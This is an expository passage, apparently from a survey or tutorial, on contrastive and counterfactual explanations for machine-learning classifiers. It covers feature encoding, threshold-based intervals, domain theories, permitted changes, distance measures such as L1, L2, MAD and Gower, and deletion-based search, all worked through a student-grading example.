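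Suppose a model checks ten features and answers "yes" if any of them is red, and "no" otherwise. In the instance being explained, all ten are red, so all ten must change to get a "no". If explanations list only feature names, there is one contrastive explanation (CXp), containing all ten. Now suppose a program uses one-hot columns instead, with red, yellow and green as the complete list of values. For each feature it must switch red off and either yellow or green on, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal explanations, all the same size. If the list is incomplete, switching red off for all ten features is enough, so there is only one explanation. A reader would probably prefer "none of them may be red" to any of the 1,024.

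### Cutting a continuous feature at the model's own thresholds

A decision tree uses a continuous feature only by comparing it with finitely many thresholds. If the thresholds for a feature are $t_1 < \dots < t_k$, they divide its domain into $k + 1$ intervals. Two inputs that fall in the same interval for every feature follow the same path and get the same class. We can therefore replace each number with its interval without losing any information the tree uses. The same holds for a forest if we collect the thresholds of all its trees.

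PyXAI's *Concepts* includes a tree for the iris data that makes eight comparisons: four with petal length, two with petal width and two with sepal length. These divide the three features into five, three and three intervals, so infinitely many possible flowers reduce to 45 cells. Forests need many more comparisons. In PyXAI's *Theories*, a forest of 100 trees for a credit dataset with 14 features uses 1,378 different conditions. The intervals depend on the trained model, so they must be recomputed after retraining.

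Rounding a threshold can put a value on the wrong side. PyXAI prints one of the iris thresholds as 2.449999988. A reader who rounds this to 2.45 will expect a petal of exactly 2.45 cm to pass the test "at most 2.45", but it fails the model's actual test, "at most 2.449999988". Many search programs also have trouble at thresholds because they cannot express "strictly greater than". ocean-py's *Mathematical Model*, which describes a search over tree ensembles, requires a value on the upper side of a threshold $\tau$ to be at least $\tau + \eta$ for a small constant $\eta$. If $\eta$ is larger than the feature's step, the search will skip values the feature can take.

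Dividing a feature into intervals *before* looking at the model is much riskier. A common choice is to cut at the quartiles of the data. Suppose these cuts divide the quiz mark at 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The top interval then contains both 8 and 9, but marks of (5, 10, 5, 8) give the student a B, while (5, 10, 5, 9) give an A. Advising the student to move the quiz mark into the top interval may therefore not be enough to get an A.

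Finer intervals would make this problem rarer, but no finite number of them would remove it for the grading model. For any two quiz marks $q < q'$, we can set the project mark to 0 and choose exam and homework marks with $0.6X + 0.1H = 7 - 0.3q'$. The weighted sum is then exactly 7 with $q'$ and less than 7 with $q$, so only one of the two quiz marks gives a B. For example, with quiz marks of 5 and 6, an exam mark of 8 and a homework mark of 4 give sums of 6.7 and 7. The model can therefore give different grades for any two quiz marks, but any interval merges infinitely many of them.

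This happens because the boundary between grades depends on a sum of features. *ReasonX* (2026) keeps such boundaries as they are and uses constraints to describe the cases with the other outcome. In its example, a tree has the single test $x_1 + x_2 < 5$ and the instance is (2, 2). Neither feature has its own threshold. Raising $x_1$ to 3 changes the outcome if $x_2$ stays at 2, but if $x_2$ falls to 1, $x_1$ must reach 4. The constraint for the other outcome is $x_1 + x_2 \geq 5$, and any input that satisfies it can serve as an example. This description is exact, but the reader has to understand an inequality in two variables.

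### Conditions that cannot vary separately

Turning thresholds into yes-or-no conditions makes a continuous feature look like several two-valued ones. Suppose a model uses the conditions "over 30" and "over 50", and an applicant is 60, so both are true. Flipping only "over 50" describes someone between 30 and 50, but flipping only "over 30" describes someone who is over 50 and not over 30, which is impossible. In general, $k$ thresholds allow $2^k$ combinations of answers, but only $k + 1$ of them can occur.

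A program that overlooks this can give false explanations. Suppose a model has two small trees and approves a loan only if both vote for it. One votes for applicants who are not over 30, and the other for applicants who are over 50. The 60-year-old gets one vote. Changing "over 30" to false while leaving "over 50" true makes both trees vote for approval, so the program reports that the applicant's age explains the refusal, even though the model approves no one at any age.

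Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers*, point out that if a model's features have been converted to yes-or-no columns, sound explanation requires knowing which columns came from which feature and reasoning about those columns in groups. Their own method avoids conversion. Each branch of a tree carries a set of values for one feature, such as "age in the thirties". They label the branch 1 if the instance's value belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. Changing a set of features can then change the class if some path to another class uses branches labelled 0 only at tests of those features. Allowing age to change frees every test of age together. The method assumes that no path contradicts itself, which needs checking because Huang and colleagues found published decision trees with contradictory paths.

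The result is again a list of feature names. Audemard and colleagues prefer to keep the conditions because they include the thresholds. In their example, a model grants a loan to applicants with an income of at least \$40,000, or at least \$30,000 if they have repaid an earlier loan. Bob earns \$20,000 and has repaid a loan. His only CXp is {income}, whereas the explanation {income at least \$30,000} also gives the amount he needs.

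To exclude impossible people, they add a *domain theory* $\Sigma$, a formula stating how the conditions are connected. Here it says that an income of at least \$40,000 is also at least \$30,000. For a model *f* and an instance $\mathbf{x}$, a set *c* of conditions is a contrastive explanation if flipping exactly those conditions gives a case $\mathbf{x}_c$ with

$$\mathbf{x}_c \models \Sigma \quad \text{and} \quad f(\mathbf{x}_c) \neq f(\mathbf{x})$$

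Without $\Sigma$, "at least \$40,000" would be a second explanation for Bob, even though it describes a person who earns at least \$40,000 but not at least \$30,000. With $\Sigma$, only "at least \$30,000" remains. Because each condition has two values, the set determines the changed case completely, as with yes-or-no features. However, the case is now a range of incomes from \$30,000 up to \$40,000, so it doesn't specify an exact income.

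A domain theory can also state links between different features. *PyXAI*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, gives the example of a model that tests whether someone is at least 18 and has a separate column for being of age. The two must change together. Some links come from how the programmer encoded the data, and others from people who know the subject. Links can also be extracted from the data. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, by Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), does this and uses the mined rules to help produce abductive explanations. Mined rules need more caution in contrastive explanations, because a combination that never occurs in a few thousand records may be rare rather than impossible, and a rule that forbids it would hide a change that somebody could make. Elaborate theories also take more computing time. Audemard and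 colleagues prove that with an arbitrary theory, finding even one contrastive explanation is NP-hard for a tree with a single test.

### From conditions back to features

Readers want explanations in terms of features such as income, so a program that works with conditions on those features has to translate its result. By default, PyXAI drops redundant conditions and keeps the tightest bound on each feature. For an iris with a petal length of 1.4 cm, it reduces four conditions to "at most 2.45 cm", which implies the other three.

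When a contrastive explanation has several bounds on the same feature, the simplified version has to keep the loosest one rather than the tightest. In an example from PyXAI's documentation, a model requires an income of 30,000, or of 20,000 with a repaid loan, and an applicant has an income of 18,000 and no repaid loan. One explanation consists of the conditions "below 30,000" and "below 20,000", both of which must cease to hold. An applicant who read only the tightest bound, "below 20,000", might raise her income to 25,000 and be turned down again. PyXAI therefore has a separate setting for contrastive explanations, with which it prints "below 30,000".

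The example also shows that an incorrect search can produce a correct line of output. Without a domain theory, PyXAI flips only "at least 30,000", which would mean earning at least 30,000 but less than 20,000, and prints "below 30,000". With the theory, it flips both income conditions and prints the same text. The impossible case needs one flip and each real case needs two, so without the theory, a search for the smallest explanation stops at the impossible one. With the theory, the applicant also learns that an income of 20,000 would be enough if she had repaid a loan.

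Simplifying too early causes a related error. Audemard and colleagues consider Alice, who earns \$45,000, has repaid a loan and gets a new one. To lose the new loan through income alone, she must fall below both \$40,000 and \$30,000. Since earning at least \$40,000 implies earning at least \$30,000, a program might keep only the "at least \$40,000" condition. But if her income fell to between \$30,000 and \$40,000, her repaid loan would still get her approved, so the shortened set is no longer a contrastive explanation.

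### Changes open to the person

So far the description has only excluded cases that could not exist. Someone who wants advice also needs to exclude cases that they could not become. Ustun and colleagues do this with an action set. An action is a list $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ of amounts to add to the features, and $A_j(\mathbf{x})$ contains the amounts that a person with features $\mathbf{x}$ can add to feature *j*. A feature is *immutable* if $A_j(\mathbf{x})$ contains only 0 for everyone, and *conditionally immutable* if this is true only for some people. For example, having a doctorate is conditionally immutable because a person can earn one but cannot lose it.

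Suppose the student with the B is taking a course with the following rules.

| Mark | Now | Can become | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 5 | 5, 6, …, 10 | The better of two attempts counts |
| Exam | 10 | 10 | The exam is over |
| Homework | 5 | 5, 5.5, …, 10 | Late work can only add marks |
| Project | 8 | 8, 9, 10 | A revision cannot lower the mark |

These rules leave 6 × 1 × 11 × 3 = 198 cases. If there is time to resit the quiz or revise the project but not both, 88 remain, and 56 of them give an A. If the teacher cancels both the resit and the revision, only homework can change, and none of the 11 remaining cases gives an A. A search of the whole action set can prove that no permitted change works. Ustun and colleagues consider this proof as important as finding a change, because it identifies people who have no recourse under a model.

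The direction in which a feature can change is separate from the direction in which the model's output responds. For example, a credit model may favour younger applicants, while applicants only get older. We can calculate the model's response from its formula, but we need knowledge of the world to determine which direction of change is permitted.

Limiting the permitted changes to those the model rewards can cause errors. To save time, Ustun and colleagues drop every action that moves a feature against the sign of its weight. This is harmless in a linear model whose features can change independently, because such an action takes effort and brings approval no closer. It could cause errors if a user added a link such as "a new degree takes at least three years". If the model favoured youth, the search would already have dropped every increase in age, so it could never suggest a degree, even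 to people whose score would gain more from the degree than it would lose from three more years of age.

El Zini, Mansour and Awad (2023), in *CEnt*, compare ten methods and credit four with handling features that can change in only one direction, though one does so just by filtering the results afterwards. Their own method is the only one to meet every criterion in the comparison, but they chose the criteria. They list the method of Ustun and colleagues as handling only two-valued categories, although Ustun and colleagues say it handles categorical features in general. CEnt fits a small decision tree around the instance, looks for the path to the other outcome with the lowest total penalty, and gives forbidden directions an infinite penalty. El Zini and colleagues use age as their example of a feature that can only rise, yet treat it as fixed in two of their four datasets, where the method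 therefore cannot suggest waiting a year and applying again.

Whether to exclude immutable features depends on what the explanation is for. In PyXAI's *Contrastive Reasons* for boosted trees, a model predicts that a defendant will not reoffend, and the explanation consists of his number of prior offences and his being African American. (The printed bound on prior offences is 28, but the accompanying text says 4, so one must be wrong.) Nobody can change their ethnic origin, so a tool for giving advice should leave it out, but someone checking the model for discrimination needs to see it. Ustun and colleagues say that the actions in their framework do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction. It seems best to record which features are immutable but exclude them only when the user has asked for advice.

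### Changes that bring others with them

The definition of a CXp keeps every feature outside the CXp at its current value. This is fine as a statement about the model's inputs, but a person who changes one feature may also change others. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job raises their income but also resets their years with their current employer to zero.

Suppose that practice on homework also improves the quiz mark, and that for this student $Q = 0.8H + 1$, which fits the current marks of 5 on both. As before, {H} is not a CXp. But if the student actually raises the homework mark to 8, the quiz mark rises to 7.4 and the weighted sum is 2.22 + 6 + 0.8 = 9.02, so the student gets an A by changing a feature that no CXp contains.

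A domain theory cannot express this. Adding the equation to $\Sigma$ would forbid a quiz mark of 10 with a homework mark of 5, although a student might achieve that by revising from the textbook. The dependence runs only from homework to the quiz. A structural causal model can represent this direction because each of its equations specifies which variable responds to which.

Such causal models are rarely available. El Zini and colleagues call acquiring causal graphs daunting and regard this as a barrier to methods that depend on them. A graph that shows only which features affect which would not be enough, because the size of each effect also matters. If each extra homework mark adds less than a third of a mark to the quiz, even full marks for homework leave the student with a B. Estimating that effect well enough to give advice would require data on what happens when students change their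 habits, which the records used to train a model seldom contain.

Some advice is safe without a causal model. Raising the project mark to 9 gives an A whatever the other three marks are, even if working on the project lowers them. Raising the quiz mark to 9 is less safe, because a student who lets homework fall below 3 while preparing for the resit loses the A.

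## Measuring the size of a change

The student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8) can turn the B into an A by raising the project mark from 8 to 9 or the quiz mark from 5 to 25/3. To find the smaller change, a method that returns the nearest changed case uses a *cost function*, which assigns a number to every change. Even for this student, the smallest change can be to the project mark, the quiz mark, or both the quiz and homework marks, depending on which common cost function is used.

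### Counting changes and adding them up

Let $a_j$ be the amount added to feature *j*. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), the simplest and most widely used approach is to measure distance between the two cases, usually with one of these formulas:

$$\|\mathbf{a}\|_0 = |\{j : a_j \neq 0\}|, \quad \|\mathbf{a}\|_1 = \sum_j |a_j|, \quad \|\mathbf{a}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}, \quad \|\mathbf{a}\|_\infty = \max_j |a_j|$$

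L0 counts the changed features, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. They differ in the size they give to a change in one feature compared with the same total change spread over several.

| Cost function | One mark up by 4 | Four marks up by 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | 4 | 4 |
| L2 | 4 | 2 |
| L∞ | 4 | 1 |

L0 favours changing few features, while L2 and L∞ favour small changes to many. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls these aims sparsity and proximity. L1 favours neither in this table, but in practice it often favours changing few features, and the linear case below shows why.

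A change that is smallest by L0 alters the features of a smallest CXp. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) treats the smallest explanations separately from merely minimal ones. Susan's CXps are {age} and {weight, blood type}, so a search by L0 would return only a change of age to under 55 and would leave out her weight.

Bertossi assumes that every feature is categorical, with no order among its values, so the natural measure is the number of features changed. For numeric features, this count is too coarse because it ignores how far each value moves. Raising *R* by 1, raising *Q* by 3.33 and raising *Q* to 10 all have an L0 distance of 1. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every case with the lowest L0 distance for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, treating all values between two neighbouring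 thresholds as one. The search hit its five-minute limit for 428 predictions. For the rest, the number of tied cases ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

### The smallest change for a linear score

Suppose a model adds up its features with weights $w_j$, and the instance needs *g* more points to reach the foil. A change works if $\sum_j w_j a_j \geq g$. No feature adds more to the score per unit of change than the one with the largest weight, so

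$$g \leq \sum_j w_j a_j \leq \max_j |w_j| \sum_j |a_j|, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \|\mathbf{a}\|_1 \geq \frac{g}{\max_j |w_j|}$$

Putting the entire change into the feature with the largest weight achieves this bound. Changing any other feature adds the same L1 distance per unit but affects the model's output less. This is why minimizing L1 distance tends to change few features, even though the distance itself depends only on the total amount of change, not on how it is spread across features.

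For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g \leq \|\mathbf{w}\|_2 \|\mathbf{a}\|_2$, so the cost is at least $g / \|\mathbf{w}\|_2$. Only one change achieves it:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{g}{\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2}\, \mathbf{w}$$

Every feature with a non-zero weight now changes in proportion to its weight. When the changes are squared, a small change to any one feature adds almost nothing to the total, so the total is smallest when the change is spread across all these features.

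The grading model is not linear, because it takes the larger of the weighted sum and the project mark, so there are two routes to an A. Under both L1 and L2, the project route requires a change of size 1, which is smaller than the change required through the weighted sum. If the deadline for revising the project has passed, only the weighted sum can raise the grade to an A. The student needs 1 more point, and the exam mark is already at 10, so it must come from the quiz, with weight 0.3, and homework, with weight 0.1.

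| Cost function | Cheapest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *Q* up by 3.33 | 3.33 |
| L2 | *Q* up by 3, *H* up by 1 | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ |
| L∞ | *Q* and *H* both up by 2.5 | 2.5 |

The L2 answer has size 4 under L1, and the L1 answer has size 3.33 under L2, so neither answer is the smallest change under the other measure.

Limits on the features can spread the change across several of them under L1 as well. Consider a student with 9 in the exam, 5 in the quiz and homework, and no way to improve the project. The weighted sum is 7.4. An exam mark raises the sum more than a quiz or homework mark does, but the student can gain only one more, which adds 0.6 points. The remaining point has to come from the quiz, so the smallest L1 change raises *X* by 1 and *Q* by 3.33.

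These results are about the true minimum, which a search may not find. Ignatiev and colleagues also ran an implementation of a well-known method that minimises a scaled L1 cost. On average, the datasets had 27 features, the cases it returned differed from the instance in about 20, and the CXps for the same predictions had about 2. The implementation starts from a randomly chosen record of the other class and requires the model to be completely confident in that class, so the result probably reflects the search more than the cost function. They warn against reading it as a ranking of methods. Still, a user who wants short explanations should count the changes rather than assume that L1 has kept them few.

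### Units and scales

The units of a feature affect the result of every formula here except L0. If the teacher recorded quiz marks out of 100, the same improvement in the quiz would measure 33.3 instead of 3.33.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, show how badly this can go. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. Then they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. The table shows two of the students, one predicted to do better than average and one worse.

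| Cost function | Better student: GPA, LSAT | Worse student: GPA, LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 3.7, 48.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| L2, no scaling | −1.6, 45.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 33.1 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7, 32.4 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in GPA counts as much as a one-point change in LSAT score, although LSAT scores vary far more. The search therefore mostly changes the GPA, producing a negative value for one student and 8.4 for the other, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Scaling keeps the values in a sensible range, and the L1 version leaves the GPA unchanged.

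(The scaled L2 formula that Wachter and colleagues print divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, not by its square. Recording LSAT scores in tenths of a point would multiply that feature's term by ten, so the formula as printed still depends on units. Dividing by the variance removes the problem.)

Their recommended measure, which they call a "sensible first choice", divides each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To find it, take the feature's median, work out how far each record lies from it, and take the median of those distances:

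$$\text{cost}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_j \frac{|a_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}, \qquad \text{MAD}_j = \text{median}_i\, \big|x_{ij} - \text{median}_k(x_{kj})\big|$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature *j* in record *i*. In an example about house prices in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), the MAD is 1 for bedrooms and 608.5 for square feet. One extra bedroom therefore counts as much as 608.5 extra square feet.

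To compare the common scales on the grading example, suppose the student is in a class of nine with these marks:

- Quiz: 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
- Project: 0, 7.5, 7.75, 7.75, 8, 8, 8.25, 8.5, 9

The MAD is 2 for the quiz and 0.25 for the project.

| Scale | *R* up by 1 | *Q* up by 3.33 | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.33 | Project |
| Range | 0.11 | 0.37 | Project |
| Standard deviation | 0.39 | 1.20 | Project |
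| MAD | 4 | 1.67 | Quiz |
| Percentile shift | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie |

The MAD reverses the order because most project marks lie close together, so a rise of one mark looks large. The range and the standard deviation don't show this because they are inflated by one student who skipped the optional project and got 0. Suppose that student had 6 in the quiz. If we drop their record, the scaled costs for the project and the quiz become 0.67 and 0.37 under the range, and 2.22 and 1.14 under the standard deviation. Both measures now favour the quiz, so their advice to all the other students had depended on that one record. The order under the MAD stays the same without it, which is the resistance to outliers that Wachter and colleagues wanted.

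That resistance can also make the MAD 0. If more than half the class had skipped the project, the median and the MAD would both be 0, and the formula would divide by zero. The same happens with any yes-or-no feature unless the two values are equally common. A program has to use some other scale for such features, and the explanation may then depend on which scale it uses.

Percentile shift, which Ustun and colleagues use, measures how many people a change would take someone past. If $F_j(v)$ is the share of people whose value for feature *j* is at most *v*, the cost is

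$$\max_j \big|F_j(v_j + a_j) - F_j(v_j)\big|$$

The two changes tie because each takes the student with the B past, or level with, three of the nine people in the class. Only the order of the values matters, so a change in income has the same size whether a lender records income in pounds or as a logarithm. But a change across a range with no people in it has a size of zero, as going from 9 to 10 for the project would, because nobody in the class has more than 9. Taking the maximum also means that a second change adds nothing to the overall size if it is no larger than the first.

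Ustun and colleagues also proposed a logarithmic version of the percentile cost, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) adapts it so that a change counts as larger for people who start near either end of the distribution. L1 and L2 cannot capture this because they give a rise from 5 to 6 the same size as a rise from 9 to 10.

All these scales use differences between people to estimate how hard it is for one person to change. We cannot tell from the project marks alone whether their narrow spread means that an extra mark is hard to get, or that the teacher gives nearly everyone an 8 and would readily give a 9 for a better conclusion.

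The right scale for a feature can depend on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people can use a changed case to check their records for mistakes. Suppose errors in different features are independent, and the error $a_j$ in feature $j$ follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-|a_j|/b_j}$. The most probable set of errors that would explain the outcome is then the one with the smallest $\sum_j |a_j|/b_j$. This is a scaled L1 distance, but the scale $b_j$ is now the typical size of an error in feature $j$. Incomes might differ by tens of thousands of pounds between applicants, while most payroll errors are a few hundred pounds.

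The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reports that the choice of distance significantly affects results, and lists several others in use. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. Suppose quiz and homework marks, each measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation then gives a distance of 1.05, while raising only the quiz mark gives 1.67. This makes more sense as a measure of how unusual the change looks, since students who do better in one usually do better in the other. It doesn't make sense as a measure of effort, because raising both marks takes more work than raising one.

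The choice of measure also determines which features an explanation mentions. Wachter and colleagues found that their scaled searches changed the race of the black students but not that of the white students, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. They point out that a model's predictions may still depend on race even if the nearest case leaves race unchanged, because changing another feature may have produced a closer case.

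### Categories, grades and numbers together

Blood types cannot be subtracted, so a model with mixed features needs a rule for each type. The best-known combination is *Gower distance*, which *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses to judge how close language models' own counterfactuals come to the nearest possible one. Each feature contributes a number from 0 to 1:

- a number contributes the size of its change divided by the feature's range;
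- a category contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes;
- an ordered grade contributes its change in rank divided by the largest possible change in rank.

The distance is the average of these contributions. (The paper's general formula averages similarities instead, so that identical cases would score 1, but its simplified version is a true distance.)

For Susan, changing her age group contributes 1 and gives a distance of 1/3. Moving from overweight to normal is one step out of two and contributes 0.5, while changing her blood type contributes 1. Normal weight with type AB or O therefore has a distance of 0.5, and either combination reverses the first model's judgment. Underweight with type O also reverses it, at a distance of 0.67. The measure sensibly treats normal weight as a smaller change than underweight, but it doesn't distinguish between AB and O.

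Gower distance makes a changed category as costly as moving a number across its entire range. *ElliCE* (2026) describes a variant in which a changed category costs much less:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j\ \text{continuous}} a_j^2 + \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} u_j\, \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq v_j]}$$

The continuous features are measured in standard deviations, and $u_j$ is an optional weight for changing category *j*. If the weight is 1, changing a category adds as much to the distance as changing a continuous feature by one standard deviation. In the class of nine, that is about 2.8 quiz marks, whereas under Gower distance a changed category is equivalent to 9 marks. Neither figure is based on any fact about categories. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* describes the common practice as adding the numerical and categorical distances, possibly with weights. The weights determine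 how readily a search changes a category.

One-hot encoding can unintentionally distort the size of a change. A change from blood type A to type O alters two columns, so its L1 distance is 2. If the programmer has left out the column for O, the same change alters only one column and has a distance of 1, while a change from A to B still has a distance of 2. Type O then seems closer to A than B does. Dividing each column by its standard deviation exaggerates changes that involve rare values. If 4% of people have a value, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so acquiring that value adds about 5 to the distance for that column alone. A program can avoid both problems by measuring the change on the original feature.

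Someone who knows the subject can also set the costs directly. The solver that Ustun and colleagues use stores a separate cost for every permitted change to a feature. A user could assign a low cost to moving from a low to a medium grade average and a high cost to moving from medium to high, or a higher cost to gaining a qualification than to closing an account. They require only that making no change has zero cost and that a larger change never has a lower cost than a smaller one.

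### When there is no smallest change

For an A, the final score must be *at least* 9, so a project mark of exactly 9 is enough and a smallest change exists. For a C, the score must be *below* 7. The student with the B needs a project mark below 7 and, if the exam is the only other mark that changes, an exam mark below 25/3. A project mark of 6.9 works, 6.99 is closer, and 6.999 is closer still. The L1 distance approaches 1 + 1.67 = 2.67, but no change that gives a C has that distance. A program asked for the minimum may return marks of exactly 7 and 25/3, which give a B.

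One remedy is to specify the step size. If the teacher marks in tenths, the nearest C has *X* = 8.3 and *R* = 6.9, a change of size 2.8. If the teacher marks in whole numbers, the nearest C has *X* = 8 and *R* = 6, a change of size 4. With a finite list of possible marks, a smallest change always exists if any change works. If the marks are continuous, it is more accurate to report the limit and say that the mark must fall below it.

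The limit of a reported range may reflect a step size chosen for convenience rather than the model itself. The algorithm that Izza and colleagues use to widen an explanation has a precision setting. In one of their examples, the range of project marks that keeps a B ends at 8.8, although any mark below 9 would keep it. The quiz range in the same example ends at 6.6, but the true limit is 6.67. Both figures are consistent with a step of 0.2.

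Even where the minimum change exists, it lies on the boundary, so a small error can keep the outcome from changing. A student who rounds 25/3 to 8.33 gets a weighted sum of 8.999 instead of 9, and another B. Requiring a score of 9.1 leaves a margin for such errors but raises the quiz mark needed by a further 0.33, since each quiz mark is worth 0.3 points. How large the margin should be depends on how precisely the person can hit the target, which again is not in the model.

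### The dispute over a common scale

Every measure of the size of a change sets an exchange rate between features, even L0, which counts any change to any feature as the same size. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that the training data cannot supply this rate. In its example, two lenders have different training data, so one's scaling makes a year in the same job equivalent to \$5,000 of income and the other's makes it equivalent to \$10,000. Suppose both use the same lending rule and would approve the same applicant with either one more year in the job or \$7,500 more income. For the first lender, the extra income is equivalent to a year and a half in the job, so it recommends waiting. For the second, it is equivalent to three quarters of a year, so it recommends earning more.

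In their view, the rate should reflect the money, effort or time a change really takes, but that varies from person to person. Someone who could move to a better-paid job tomorrow should hear about income, while someone who would need six gruelling months to earn a raise might as well wait six months to meet the length-of-employment rule. A higher income is also worth having for its own sake, so for some applicants that change may be a net benefit, which a distance can't represent because it can't be negative. And a lender that sets the rate can choose one that serves its own interest.

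Wachter and colleagues recommend refining their scale for each subject and task, and note that philosophers have long debated how to measure distance between possible worlds without agreeing. They never claimed that the scale was neutral, so the objection that it isn't applies more strongly to software that uses a default scale and presents the result as *the* closest case.

The CXps of Ignatiev and colleagues require no distance measure, since they depend only on which sets of features can change the outcome. But {Q} and {R} are both CXps, so a program that reports only one must still choose which. If it searches by trying to fix each feature in turn, the order of the features determines which CXp it reports, and that order is no better justified than a choice of scale.

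Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several alternatives rather than a single closest case. Ustun and colleagues do this with a *flipset*, a list of separate changes that would each reverse the decision. In their example, a person refused credit could reduce their number of credit cards from five to three, cut their debt from \$3,250 to \$1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

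For small problems, such a list can avoid the exchange rate completely. Under the course rules given earlier, quiz and project marks rise in whole marks, homework rises in half marks, and the exam is over. Leave out any change that asks for at least as much in every mark as another successful change, and more in some mark. Only four ways to get an A remain:

- *R* up by 1
- *Q* up by 4
- *Q* up by 3 and *H* up by 1
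- *Q* up by 2 and *H* up by 4

If a cost function never assigns a lower value to a larger change, at least one of these four minimizes it, whatever its scale. The student can choose among them based on how much spare time there is and how the last quiz went. With dozens of features, the list may be far too long to read, and a program that shortens it needs a way to measure which entries are most useful or most different from one another.

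Barocas and colleagues regard diverse lists, interactive tools and asking people about their preferences as perhaps the most promising responses. But people may be unable to state all their constraints, and a lender that collects enough information to infer them intrudes on their privacy. Long lists and interactive tools also reveal how the model works. For example, a student could guess from the last two entries above that one quiz mark is worth about three homework marks, and the true ratio is exactly three. A lender that treats its model as a trade secret would probably object to applicants learning this much about it.

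Barocas and colleagues want decision makers to disclose, at the very least, the method behind an explanation. For the student with the B, that would mean disclosing that the quiz is the smaller change when each mark is divided by its median absolute deviation in this class, and that the project is the smaller change without that division.

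## Finding a changed case that reaches the other outcome

A cost function ranks changed cases, but a program has to find them first. For the student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8), we can work out by hand which changes turn the B into an A. For a model with hundreds of trees or thousands of artificial neurons, we need a systematic search. Exact methods use the model's structure and can prove that no closer case exists, or that no changed case reaches the other outcome. Heuristic methods run the model on trial inputs, or follow its slope, and return the best case they find.

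### Deleting features one at a time

The usual procedure for finding a CXp starts with all the features and removes those it can do without:

1. Let every feature change freely.
2. Take the next feature and fix it at its value in the instance.
3. Test whether the features that are still free can change the outcome. If they can, leave this feature fixed. If they cannot, free it again permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining features. Those that are free at the end form a CXp.

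For the student with the B, testing the marks in the order *Q*, *X*, *H*, *R* gives {R}.

| Mark to fix | Marks still free | Can the grade change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* | *X*, *H*, *R* | Yes, with *R* at 9 | Leave *Q* fixed |
| *X* | *H*, *R* | Yes, with *R* at 9 | Leave *X* fixed |
| *H* | *R* | Yes, with *R* at 9 | Leave *H* fixed |
| *R* | none | No | Free *R* again |

In the reverse order, the program fixes *R* first. The grade can still change, because a quiz mark of 10 brings the weighted sum to 9.5. The same change works after the program fixes *H* and *X*, so the result is {Q}.

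One pass is enough because any outcome the model can reach with fewer free features, it can also reach with more. If the procedure cannot fix a feature while many others are free, it cannot fix that feature later when fewer are. A model with *m* features therefore needs *m* tests. The procedure can find any CXp if it tests that CXp's features last, but it may not find the smallest one. For Susan, whose CXps are {age} and {weight, blood type}, testing age first returns {weight, blood type}.

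To answer "why not a C?", the program tests whether the free marks can produce a C. The order *Q*, *X*, *H*, *R* then gives {X, R}, and the reverse order gives {Q, R}.

The witness behind a "yes" can be any values that reach the other outcome, so the change may be larger than necessary. For {R}, the witness may be a project mark of 10 when 9 would be enough. A second step minimises the size of the change over the features in the CXp, which gives a mark of 9 for the project or 25/3 for the quiz.

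The second step cannot correct a poor choice of features in the first. If the order of the features led to {Q}, the smallest L1 change is 3.33, although raising the project mark by 1 would have been enough. If the student can no longer revise the project, the smallest L2 change raises the quiz mark by 3 and the homework mark by 1. No CXp contains both of those marks, because changing the quiz mark alone is enough. A program that must return the nearest case therefore has to minimise over all the features at once.

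### Monotone models

How to carry out the test in step 3 depends on the model. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for monotone models that requires only running the model. It also requires each feature's values to be ordered, with a lowest and a highest value.

The program builds two inputs that keep the instance's values for the fixed features. The lower input *L* has the lowest possible value for each free feature, and the upper input *U* has the highest. Every case the free features can produce lies between the two. If *L* and *U* get the same class, so does every case between them. If they get different classes, at least one of them is a witness.

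| Marks fixed so far | *L* | Grade | *U* | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | F | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A |
| *Q* | (5, 0, 0, 0) | F | (5, 10, 10, 10) | A |
| *Q*, *X* | (5, 10, 0, 0) | B | (5, 10, 10, 10) | A |
| *Q*, *X*, *H* | (5, 10, 5, 0) | B | (5, 10, 5, 10) | A |
| all | (5, 10, 5, 8) | B | (5, 10, 5, 8) | B |

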